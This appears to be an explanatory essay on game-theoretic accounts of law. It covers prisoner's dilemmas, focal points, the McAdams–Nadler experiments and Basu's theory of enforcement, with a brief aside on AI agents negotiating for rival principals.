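# Law as a solution to coordination and cooperation problems, among people and among AI agents

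## What does it mean to explain law with game theory?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars use it to ask what problems people would face without legal rules, how rules could solve them, and why mainly self-interested people would obey them. Much of this work concerns two kinds of problem. In a cooperation problem, everyone would do better if all showed restraint, but each person would do better still by being the exception. For example, people underpay their taxes or draw more than their share from a common well. In a coordination problem, nobody has a reason to cheat, but people need to settle on the same one of several workable arrangements, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road.

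### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to them and the payoffs that result. A player may be a person, a firm or a state. A strategy is a plan for every situation the game can produce; in the simplest games it is a single move. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Game theorists treat equilibria as predictions because players who reach one have no reason to deviate on their own, but an equilibrium need not be good for the players.

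The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story for an audience of psychologists. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences on a firearms charge. Put numbers in place of the sentences, and call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting":

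| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

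The simplest way to add law to this game is to have a court fine anyone who defects an amount *f*. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 5 − *f*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when *f* is above 2, and defecting against a defector brings 1 − *f*, which is less than the 0 from cooperating when *f* is above 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Both players then cooperate, so neither pays the fine. If the court catches only one defector in four, the fine has to exceed 8 to have the same average effect. This assumes that officials can see who defected, can collect the money, and are willing to do so.

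### Repetition in place of a fine

Two players who expect to meet again may be able to do without the court. Suppose both follow what game theorists call the grim strategy: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff against this period's. A payoff two periods away then counts for δ², and so on. Steady cooperation is worth

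3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects today gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ is at least 0.5. The defector gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later period, and at δ = 0.5 those losses add up to exactly 2 in today's terms. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. A fine can add to the effect of repetition. A fine of 0.5, though far too small to deter defection in a single meeting, lowers the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.375.

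The discount factor can stand for impatience or for the chance of meeting again, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Some writers have used it to explain why people tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. It also matters that nobody knows which meeting will be the last. If both players know that the game ends after round 100, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 100, so neither has any future cooperation to protect in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds.

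Patient players can sustain other outcomes besides cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because they knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version, in which any "individually rational" payoffs of the one-shot game can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. With more than two players, this version adds a technical condition. Payoffs are individually rational when each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. In the matrix above, that minimum is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less.

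The theorem also allows many equilibria other than full cooperation. Suppose B always cooperates while A defects in every third round. A then averages about 3.67 and B averages 2, which a patient B will accept if the alternative is getting 1 in every round forever. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, at any value of δ. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, the requirement of equilibrium places "virtually no restrictions on observable behavior". A scholar who finds a village where people keep their bargains, and reports that they are playing a repeated game, has explained how the practice could last but not why this village has it and the next one does not.

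### Choosing among equilibria

On the road the difficulty of choosing an equilibrium appears by itself, with no temptation to cheat:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a pure coordination game. It has two equilibria in which all drivers use the same side, and the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one over the other. Once everyone else keeps right, a driver hardly needs the threat of a fine to do the same.

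The drivers need a shared expectation, which includes expectations about each other's expectations. A keeps right because A expects B to, B keeps right because B expects A to, and each must expect the other to expect it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates the lack of it with a pedestrian who causes a traffic jam by crossing against a red light that all the motorists had seen and she had not. Everyone wanted to avoid the jam, but they were not acting on the same information.

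The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often coordinate without having agreed on anything. He asked respondents where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had fixed only the day. A majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Asked to name the same positive number as a partner, 40 per cent chose 1; when a match would win them that number of dollars, 29 per cent chose a million. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which is an equilibrium that players choose because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. Which answer stands out depends on the players. McAdams (2008) points out in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, and people from there tend to arrive in New York at Grand Central.

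### From Hobbes to Ullmann-Margalit

Both problems are much older than the mathematics. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a condition of war, and escape it by contracting to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish them. On this view, law is force that ends conflict. In the terms used above, the sovereign is whoever levies the fine of more than 2.

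As Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) notes, David Hume agreed with Hobbes that property is a human creation but held that it could exist without political authority. In *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), Hume traced the rules of justice to "the artifice of men", by which he meant convention. Two men in a rowing boat fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything, because neither gets anywhere unless both row. He thought people come to leave each other's possessions alone in much the same way. He also objected to Hobbes's starting with a contract. A contract is a kind of promise, and promising itself rests on convention, so people without conventions could not make one. Hume also described a cooperation problem between two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one who helps first has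 no assurance of any return, so both work alone and lose their harvests.

The philosopher David Lewis developed the boat example into a theory. In *Convention* (1969), he defined a convention as a regularity in a population's behavior in a recurring situation that meets certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets these out. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences. If all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last one conform too. There is also an alternative regularity that they would have preferred in the same way had it been the established one. All of this has to be common knowledge. The condition about an alternative captures the arbitrariness of conventions, such as driving on the right when driving on the left would have worked just as well.

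Property fits Lewis's definition much less well than driving does. The economist Robert Sugden considered people who follow the rule "fight for what you already hold, and give way otherwise". The rule is an equilibrium, but a person who holds something would be happy for everyone else to give way all the time, so people lack the shared preference for general conformity that the definition requires. Much of law resembles Sugden's case more than Lewis's.

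Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) brought the two lines together. She argued that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems that arise in certain types of social situation, and she examined three: prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems and inequality. The third is a problem for any account of law as a bargain from which everybody gains, because what she called norms of partiality stabilise an arrangement that favours one side. Her examples include the ban on trespass and the institution of inheritance. She also noted that the law sometimes has good reason to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that would like to fix prices face one, and antitrust law is meant to stop them from escaping it.

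Ullman-Margalit called the kind of explanation she gave in *The Emergence of Norms* "rational reconstruction", an account of how a norm could have come about and why that would make sense, without claiming that it did come about that way. Sunstein (2016), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, credits her with perhaps the clearest game-theoretic reading of Hobbes, but wonders whether it would be better to discuss only what norms do and not how they emerge. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, makes a stronger objection. She argues that if two wholly self-interested people really are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to cooperate only gives them something new to defect from. Adding a norm that changes what they want, or a penalty that changes what they get, removes the dilemma from outside, so it cannot show that the norm arose from the dilemma.

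This objection succeeds against the fine, because the payoff matrix includes no court to impose it. It is weaker against repetition, because the same selfish players with the same payoffs can sustain cooperation themselves once the discount factor δ reaches 0.5. But by the folk theorem, repeated games can have many equilibria, which leaves open why the players would settle on cooperation rather than constant defection.

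### The games that lawyers left out

In *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, McAdams (2009) complained that legal scholars had enthusiastically adopted the prisoner's dilemma and largely ignored other games. A database search in August 2008 found 3,051 law publications that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and 243 that mentioned any of three equally simple coordination games. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other will and to play safe otherwise. In a battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, like two firms that need a common technical standard and would each like it to be their own. In hawk-dove, or chicken, each player wants to press on while the other yields, and the worst result for both is that neither yields.

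Counting mentions does not prove misuse, and McAdams exempts the formal modellers who publish in economics journals. The mistakes are better evidence. McAdams found several articles that called a bank run a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it is an assurance game, because a depositor who expects the others to leave their money in has no reason to withdraw. Other authors told the story of the prisoners so that both go free if both stay silent, which makes silence the best reply to silence and removes the dilemma. McAdams plausibly guesses that the dilemma attracts writers because its single equilibrium yields a tidy prediction and a sanction that solves it leaves everyone better off, whereas any solution to hawk-dove or the battle of the sexes favours somebody.

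Changing a single payoff can also turn one of these games into another. In the matrix above, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 produces an assurance game, and lowering the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to −1 produces hawk-dove. A fine of between 1 and 2 for defecting also produces hawk-dove, because defecting is still the better response to a cooperator but no longer to a defector. A penalty this weak therefore leaves the players in a contest over who gives way.

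A shared signal can help people coordinate when their interests partly conflict. In a game called the battle of the sexes, two people get payoffs of 2 and 1 if they meet at the first one's favourite restaurant, 1 and 2 if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. If they randomise separately, each expects only 2/3 in equilibrium. If they let one coin toss decide for both, each expects 3/2, and neither gains by disobeying the coin while the other follows it. The economist Robert Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a signal, such as a coin toss or a traffic light, as long as the others follow theirs.

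Repeated prisoner's dilemmas can also involve a coordination problem. McAdams borrows an example from the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast. Two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each threatens to restore its own if the other cheats. One of them then passes a health regulation that happens to keep out the other's goods. If they disagree about whether this counts as cheating, the other country retaliates, the first retaliates in return, and the agreement collapses even though both meant to keep it. To sustain the agreement, they needed a shared definition of cheating as well as patience.

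### Three jobs for law

Law may therefore do any of three things: change payoffs, select an equilibrium, or organise punishment. The fine of more than 2 changes payoffs, as does a subsidy or an award of damages. Hobbes had changing payoffs in mind, and most people think of it first.

Selecting an equilibrium matters whenever the payoffs allow more than one, as they do in nearly every long relationship, according to the folk theorem. A rule that everyone has heard of can make one outcome stand out, and some scholars hold that law can change behavior in this way without the threat of a penalty.

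Punishment needs organising because the grim strategy relies on the victim to see the defection and retaliate, and in a city a cheat may never deal with the same victim twice. Other people then have to punish him, for example by refusing to trade with him, which is called third-party punishment. They can act together only if they agree on who has done wrong, and a public rule or judgment can create that agreement. But agreement by itself doesn't give anyone a reason to punish when doing so leaves them worse off. The fine has the same problem, because the officials who collect it are also players with their own payoffs.

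These problems also arise when many AI agents act for many principals. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If two agents make a deal for rival firms, each may serve its firm better by breaking the deal, the two may interpret its terms differently, and the other agents around them may have no reason to punish a breach.

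## How can a legal rule change behaviour without changing anyone's payoffs?

A legal rule can change what people expect one another to do. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) applied Schelling's idea of focal points to law. He argued that when people have some common interest in coordinating, a public rule makes one equilibrium stand out. Each person then expects the others to follow the rule, which gives them a reason to comply. If drivers have no custom about which side of the road to use and the government tells them to keep left, they will probably do so even if everyone knows it will never punish anyone for keeping right.

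Economists usually explain obedience to law by sanctions. Sociologists and psychologists tend to explain it by legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), McAdams denies neither but offers a third reason, that law can change what people expect others to do. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports an example he gave in a lecture on the book, a one-way sign. Even a driver with no fear of a ticket and no respect for the traffic department has good reason to follow the sign, because other drivers have seen it too. Rasmusen's (2015) review of the book, *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, adds that expectations can even outweigh a penalty. If we thought every other driver would be on the left, we would join them and accept the ticket.

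But choosing a side of the road is an easy case, and McAdams calls the point about it neither novel nor particularly important. In most legal disputes, one side loses and would have preferred the opposite rule.

### When somebody has to give way

McAdams models such disputes with the hawk-dove game. Two neighbours disagree about where their boundary runs, and each can insist on the disputed strip (Hawk) or yield it (Dove). He and the law professor Janice Nadler used these payoffs in their experiments:

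| | B plays Dove | B plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **A plays Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If both neighbours yield, they share the strip. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists takes all of it. If both insist, they fight, which leaves each of them worse off than giving in would have. The game has two equilibria in which one neighbour insists and the other yields, and the neighbours disagree about which is better.

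If B plays Hawk with probability *q*, A averages 1 − *q* by playing Dove and 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*, by playing Hawk. These averages are equal when *q* is one half. So there is also an equilibrium in which each player chooses Hawk or Dove with equal probability, and neither can gain by choosing differently. Each averages 0.5, and a quarter of their meetings end in a fight.

Now suppose A and B toss a coin that both can see. On heads, A plays Hawk and B plays Dove, and on tails they swap. Each gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 1. They would also average 1 if both always played Dove, but that arrangement is unstable because either could get 2 by switching to Hawk while the other played Dove.

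The coin comes up heads, and B now stands to get 0. B could expect 0.5 without the coin, so B may wish that nobody had tossed it. But if A is going to insist, B gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, so B does better to yield. A expects B to yield, and so does better to insist, which gives A 2, than to hold back, which gives A 1. Both do best by obeying the coin, although nobody has threatened them and the payoffs have not changed.

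The coin toss produces a correlated equilibrium here, as it did in the battle of the sexes. The players in such an equilibrium can all see the same signal, as they do with a coin or a traffic light, or a chance device can give each of them a different one.

By the formulas above, Dove is the better choice for B once *q* exceeds one half, so B does not have to be certain that A will insist. If B was undecided, any public event that makes A even slightly more likely to insist should make B yield.

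It remains unclear why anyone would act on the coin. If both neighbours ignore it and keep choosing at random, that is also an equilibrium, and so is doing the opposite of what the coin indicates. The game theorist Roger Myerson observed that players cannot gain by disobeying a mediator whom they expect the other side to obey. McAdams argues that they expect this because the mediator's suggestion stands out. He admits that this is more a matter of psychology than logic, since when there are only two options, the one nobody has mentioned is just as distinctive as the one somebody has. Still, he expects two strangers trying to name the same colour to say blue if they both watch a pointer stop at blue instead of red.

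Schelling had informal evidence for this. He asked people to imagine that one of them had lost $16 and another had found it, and that both would get nothing unless they agreed on a division. When bargaining failed, a mediator proposed $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. All the respondents accepted. Schelling also described a bystander who starts directing traffic at a jammed intersection. The bystander has no authority and cannot fine anyone, but a driver who sees him wave the other car on has good reason to stop. McAdams thinks a judge's ruling has some of the same power. It gives the winner a reason to insist and the loser a reason to expect the winner to insist, even when no sheriff will enforce the judgment.

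### What law adds to a suggestion

A newspaper can also create a focal point. If two people lose each other in a strange town and both read the same front page that morning, they may both head for the building in the photograph. McAdams gives three reasons why law will often be better at creating focal points than other messages.

Law tends to get more publicity than other messages. Governments post signs, the press covers new statutes, and people have a reason to learn about rules they might be penalised for breaking. This publicity matters a great deal because a message works only if people know that others have received it. McAdams concedes, however, that people are often ignorant of the law or mistaken about it.

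Law can also stand out among competing messages. Suppose a country needs a standard system of measurement, but its many religious leaders are split among three systems and nobody knows which has the most support. One more religious endorsement would change nothing, but a single proclamation by the state might settle the question because it is the only one of its kind, even if citizens don't think the state is wiser than the clergy. Likewise, if local governments disagreed with each other and only one religious leader spoke, people might follow that leader.

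The third advantage comes from the other two. When officials announce rules and people follow them, the officials seem able to predict behavior. People then pay more attention to the next announcement, which makes it more likely to come true.

### A spinner in place of a law

Before 2003, most experiments on third-party suggestions used games with little conflict between the players. In one that McAdams cites, players of a pure coordination game with three equilibria matched 40 per cent of the time on their own and 98 per cent of the time when the experimenters suggested an answer. This result is weak evidence of how people behave when the suggestion makes one of them the loser.

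McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, studied this question with 103 undergraduates. Eight served as leaders, and the rest played about nine rounds of the hawk-dove game above and were paid a dollar a point. No two students met more than once. The instructions used neutral labels in place of "Hawk" and "Dove" and did not mention rules or penalties. One group played without any message. In a second group, the experimenter spun a spinner before each round to select one of the two equilibria, and told players they were free to ignore it. In the other two groups, a student leader wrote the suggestion on a blackboard. Leaders were chosen by a draw in one of these groups and by the best scores in a quiz on a recent election in the other. The researchers secretly gave the leaders their messages, in the same random order that the spinner had produced.

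The students made 828 choices. With no message, 51 per cent of their choices matched what a message would have suggested, about the rate expected by chance. They followed the suggestion 65 per cent of the time with the spinner, 74 per cent with the randomly chosen leader and 76 per cent with the quiz winner. Each of the three messages had a statistically reliable effect compared with no message, and the quiz winner's advantage over the spinner was also reliable (p = 0.043). The random leader's advantage over the spinner could be due to chance (p = 0.129), as could the difference between the two kinds of leader (p = 0.791). These percentages come from the working paper; in the journal version, McAdams and Nadler (2005) report the same pattern of effects.

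The spinner result matters most for the theory, because nobody could think a spinner had authority or knew something about the dispute. The students were more willing overall to follow a suggestion to play Dove than Hawk, but the messages raised compliance by similar amounts in both cases. The design's one weakness is that McAdams and Nadler assigned whole sessions to a condition, with only two sessions for each, and their statistics adjust for repeated choices by the same student but not for students who shared a session. One unusually compliant group could therefore account for part of a difference between conditions. This matters more when comparing the quiz winner with the spinner than when comparing a message with no message.

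In a questionnaire after the game, students unexpectedly rated opponents who had followed the suggestion as fairer than those who had ignored it, with averages of 5.30 and 4.54 on a scale from 1 to 7. They considered playing Dove basically fair whatever the message had been, but playing Hawk fair only if the message had called for it. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some of law's legitimacy may come from coordination, as people begin to feel obliged to do what others expect of them.

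### Putting the law back in

An experiment that mentions law, rather than using a spinner, has to deal with whatever else the word brings to mind. Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter had already run into this problem with a game resembling an assurance game, in which many groups got stuck in the worse of two equilibria. In one version, they added 20 cents to the payoff of the choice that led to the worse one, together with a 10 per cent chance of a 200-cent "punishment" for making it. The two changes cancel out on average, yet significantly more people made the better choice. In McAdams and Nadler's view, at least three things besides a focal point could explain this. The word "punished" conveys condemnation of the choice as well as drawing attention to it. The participants may have wanted to please experimenters who obviously disapproved. And people who dislike risk would regard a small chance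 of losing 200 cents as worse than a certain loss of 20, in which case the penalty did change their payoffs.

McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tried to isolate the focal effect by comparing a legal rule's effect in two games. They described a dispute to participants, with or without a legal rule that favoured the other side, and asked whether they would insist or give in. Some participants faced a game with two equilibria, and others faced a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which insisting is the better choice whatever the other person does. Respect for the law could affect choices in both games, but a focal point could do so only in the game with two equilibria. Any additional effect of the rule in that game, compared with the prisoner's dilemma, should therefore be the focal effect.

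The first dispute was about a cat. The participant had adopted it, a thief had stolen it, and a buyer called Morgan had bought it in good faith at a farmers' market. A friend who was looking after it wanted the participant and Morgan to decide at once, without knowing each other's choice, whether to insist on keeping the cat. If both insisted in the hawk-dove version, the cat went to a faraway shelter that might destroy it, an outcome valued at −200 dollars for each of them. If both insisted in the prisoner's dilemma version, it went to a responsible owner far away, an outcome valued at 50 dollars for each. Half of the participants learned that the cat was Morgan's under an old court decision. All of them learned that a lawsuit would cost too much and that the police and courts would do nothing.

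The second dispute was between two parties to a contract who had agreed on everything except the remedy for breach. The law was only a default rule, which applies when a contract does not specify a remedy and which the parties may replace. In one version, each side would rather accept the other's remedy than have no contract, which makes the game a battle of the sexes. In the other version, each side would rather have no contract.

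| Dispute and game | Insisted, no rule mentioned | Insisted, rule favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, hawk-dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, battle of the sexes | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

In the cat study, which had 361 usable answers, the rule lowered insistence by 17 percentage points in hawk-dove and by 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The theory predicts such a difference, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), which McAdams and Nadler attribute to a lack of statistical power. The contract study had only 92 participants, all law students, but the difference between its two effects, falls of 30 and 12 points, was significant.

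The subtraction also assumes that respect for law would move equally many people in both games, which may not be true. In the prisoner's dilemma about the cat, giving in always costs the participant either 50 or 300 dollars. In hawk-dove, giving in is the better choice for anyone who thinks Morgan is more than 60 per cent likely to insist. Many participants in hawk-dove may have been close to indifferent, so a slight respect for the law could have changed their choices without changing those of people in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of what McAdams and Nadler count as a focal effect might therefore be an effect of legitimacy. The spinner experiment does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that a signal alone can change behaviour, while the 2008 studies make it plausible that legal rules are among the signals that do.

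In the cat study, the 97 people who said they had chosen what was "deserved" hardly responded to the rule. They mostly insisted on keeping the cat, whatever the law was and whatever might happen to the animal.

### Disputes with only one sensible choice

A rule without a penalty can work as a focal point only if the game has at least two equilibria, so it can't change behaviour in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has only one. It also fails in a dispute where one side doesn't mind a fight. Suppose A is strong enough to expect 0.5 from a fight instead of −1. Hawk is then A's better choice whatever B does, and a ruling for B will not make A yield. McAdams accepts this limit. He said in his Chicago lecture that some smokers are happy to get into a shouting match, and that for them "you need sanctions or legitimacy".

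How much law this limit excludes depends on how common such disputes are. McAdams and Nadler argue that most people regard violence, a public scene or an expensive lawsuit as worse than giving in, at least when the stakes are modest. Recurring cooperation problems can also involve coordination, as the tariff dispute did. Residents around a bay who want to stop overfishing could limit the number of boats, the size of the catch or the length of the season, and a legal rule could settle which limit they adopt.

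Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had groups of three decide whether to contribute to a common fund, with a penalty for withholding so small that players still earned more by withholding. When the experimenters imposed the penalty, people contributed no more than they did without it. When a majority of the group voted for it, contributions were three times as high. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some players wanted to contribute if others would, which makes this an assurance game, and that a vote for the penalty revealed an intention to contribute. If so, players contributed more because of what they learned about each other from the vote, not because of the rule itself.

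### Rules that compete with what people already expect

A legal rule may also conflict with custom or a sense of fairness. In one experiment that McAdams discusses, pairs of players could coordinate in three ways, with payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When an arbiter recommended the same unequal division in every round, more than half of the players ignored it and kept to the equal one. When the arbiter alternated between the two unequal divisions, so that the players took turns getting 7, everyone eventually followed the recommendations. McAdams illustrates the limits of a rule's influence with another of Schelling's examples, a white line on a road. Drivers will respect a line that is somewhat off centre but ignore one that leaves them a lane too narrow for a car.

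The 2008 paper identifies existing norms as law's most common competitor and concludes that law will work best where expectations are still unsettled. This is reasonable, but it is a large concession, since reformers usually want a law because people have settled on something bad.

In *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, a comment published alongside McAdams's article, Wax (2000) accepts his account of how a rule can shift expectations, but notes that his examples mostly have two convenient features. Both players face the same payoffs, and they change places over time. For example, a driver who has to wait at one crossing has priority at the next. Relations between men and women, or between racial groups, often have neither feature. People notice sex and race without help from the law, so these traits readily become the focal points that decide who insists and who yields. The people on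 the losing side can't switch roles in the next round. Wax calls the resulting norms oppressive because they produce lasting inequality between groups.

One of her examples gives the two sides, R and C, unequal payoffs:

| | C plays Dove | C plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **R plays Dove** | 8, 5 | 5, 15 |
| **R plays Hawk** | 12, 2 | −10, −2 |

The game still has two equilibria, one in which R yields and one in which C does. But a fight hurts R far more than C, and C has more to gain from winning. Against an opponent who is equally likely to insist or yield, R averages 6.5 from yielding (Dove) and 1 from insisting (Hawk), while C averages 3.5 from yielding and 6.5 from insisting. Both will therefore drift towards the convention in which C dominates. Now suppose the law declares that R should prevail. Insisting is worth the risk for R only if R is about 79 per cent sure that C will yield, and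 yielding is better for C only if C thinks it at least 71 per cent likely that R will insist. In McAdams's balanced game both figures were 50 per cent, so a declaration that can sway the evenly matched neighbours there may have no effect here.

Wax also points out that societies around the world developed similar sex roles, and infers that law did little to create them. This inference is weaker than the arithmetic, because many of those societies wrote the roles into their laws. Her argument about how such norms end is more persuasive. McAdams gave an important role to "cranks", who are free to defy a convention because they lose little from a fight. Wax thinks change depends more on people whom the convention disadvantages and whose moral outrage makes them willing to accept the losses that conflict brings. The law can encourage these people, but it does not remove those losses.

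McAdams's later work with Nadler moves toward Wax's view, though he did not answer her point by point. McAdams and Nadler acknowledge that a new right may change nothing if both sides dread litigation and still expect the old behavior. If behavior does change, they suggest, this may be because the social movement behind the law had already created its own new focal point.

That concession also bears on a complaint by Robert Ellickson, a property scholar who had found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled their disputes by their own norms. Ellickson says legal scholars pay too much attention to the state and too little to the order that people create without it. His complaint seems to apply to a theory in which an official announcement helps people avoid conflict, but McAdams holds that the theory was never about the state alone. His 2000 article allows that private people and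 institutions can create focal points and that conventions often arise without any announcement. He claims only that law can speed up this process or upset an existing convention. In 2008 he and Nadler wrote that they "make no special claim for law". This answers the complaint, but it leaves open how much of the order in any actual community is due to law, which no laboratory experiment can settle.

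The theory also treats sanctions as a separate mechanism that operates where focal points fail. Kaushik Basu, and separately George Mailath, Stephen Morris and Andrew Postlewaite, have argued that sanctions cannot be fully separate from focal points, because a statute does not change the payoffs of the officials who impose them.

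## Why would anyone enforce the law?

Officials enforce the law largely because they expect other officials to penalise them if they do not. Drivers keep to the speed limit because they fear the traffic police, but the police also need a reason to fine drivers who speed. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* (Basu, 2021), the economist Kaushik Basu answers that officers fear the head of their department if they let speeding drivers go, and the head must fear somebody too. Basu argues that, however long this chain is, nobody in it is powerful enough to sustain it alone, and only "an interlocking system of beliefs" keeps drivers and officers in line.

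Such a chain can loop back on itself, so it does not need a top. Basu's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, published in ThePrint, gives the example of caste. People who do not believe in caste may still keep its rules because others would ostracise them for breaking them. Those others may join in only because they would be ostracised too if they refused. Basu credits the idea to Hume, who wrote in 1742 that a tyrant is only one man, so his power must rest on people's opinions or on what they presume about each other's opinions.

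### Putting the officer in the game

A fine changes payoffs only if officials collect it. In his lecture *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), Basu describes an entrepreneur who is planning a coal mine when the government bans mining. If officials ignore the ban, the mine is as profitable as before. Basu had many real cases to draw on from India, his own country. In 2004–5, 54 per cent of the grain in India's public distribution system leaked out of it, and three years later the figure was still 44 per cent.

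Basu therefore adds the officer to the prisoner's dilemma as a third player. The officer can take 2 from each citizen who defects. The numbers in each cell are the payoffs of the first citizen, the second citizen and the officer.

| | Officer looks away | Officer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **Only the second defects** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **Only the first defects** | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
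| **Both defect** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the officer enforces, each citizen does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If the officer looks away, each does better by defecting. The officer does better by enforcing when both citizens cooperate and by looking away otherwise. The game therefore has two equilibria in which nobody randomises: the citizens cooperate and the officer enforces, or they defect and the officer looks away. A statute against defecting doesn't change the payoffs in the table. On Basu's account, it works by making everyone expect the better equilibrium. A statute that calls for behaviour outside any equilibrium has no effect, because some citizen or official would gain by ignoring it.

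In a review of the book, Odorović (2020) finds it odd that enforcement leaves the officer worse off, and asks what would make an officer do it. This objection is stronger if the officer chooses after seeing what the citizens have done, as officers usually do. An officer who sees a defection gets 1 from enforcing and 2 from looking away, so Basu's officer is willing to enforce only when nobody has defected. A citizen who foresees this can defect against a cooperator and get 8 instead of 7, and the better equilibrium disappears.

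Basu answers that a superior will punish the officer for failing to enforce the law. Odorović replies that only a law could give the superior a reason to do that, so the law must change payoffs. This second objection is weaker. The superior's punishment is also behaviour, and a superior could discipline an officer for ignoring fast drivers with or without a speed limit. The statute matters because it leads the officer to expect that punishment. Still, the table leaves out the superior, so the example shows that enforcement can be an equilibrium without explaining why the officer would gain from it.

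If Basu is right, a new law will do little where people expect officials to ignore it. Dasgupta and Radoniqi tested this in *Republic of Beliefs* (2021) with an experiment that manipulated participants' beliefs. They concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law is not enough to bring about the better equilibrium, especially in countries where enforcement is already leaky. In the published version (2023), they softened this to "need not be sufficient".

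Basu thinks lawmakers can take into account the motives of everyone involved. Kelley (2018) reports Basu's example of bribery in *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'*. If the law punishes both the person who pays a bribe and the official who takes it, both want to hide it, but if it fines only the official, the person who paid has no reason to help the official hide it.

### Authority as cheap talk

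Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, take the same argument further. They imagine a "Game of Life" whose players are all present and future people, and whose moves are everything those people could physically do. Enacting a statute doesn't add moves to this game or change what happens when several people try to push another into a cell. So if people care only about physical outcomes, a statute can't change which patterns of behaviour are equilibria.

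Suppose a legislature orders everyone to pay 12.27 per cent of their income in tax, and taxpayers, judges and jailers all find it best to act on the order. The same behaviour would have been an equilibrium even if the legislature had never met, as long as each person expected it of the others. Mailath and colleagues give examples of whole legal systems acting on nonexistent laws or ignoring existing ones. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property despite a constitutional guarantee of due process, and the courts, including the Supreme Court, allowed it. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years, but shops sold them openly.

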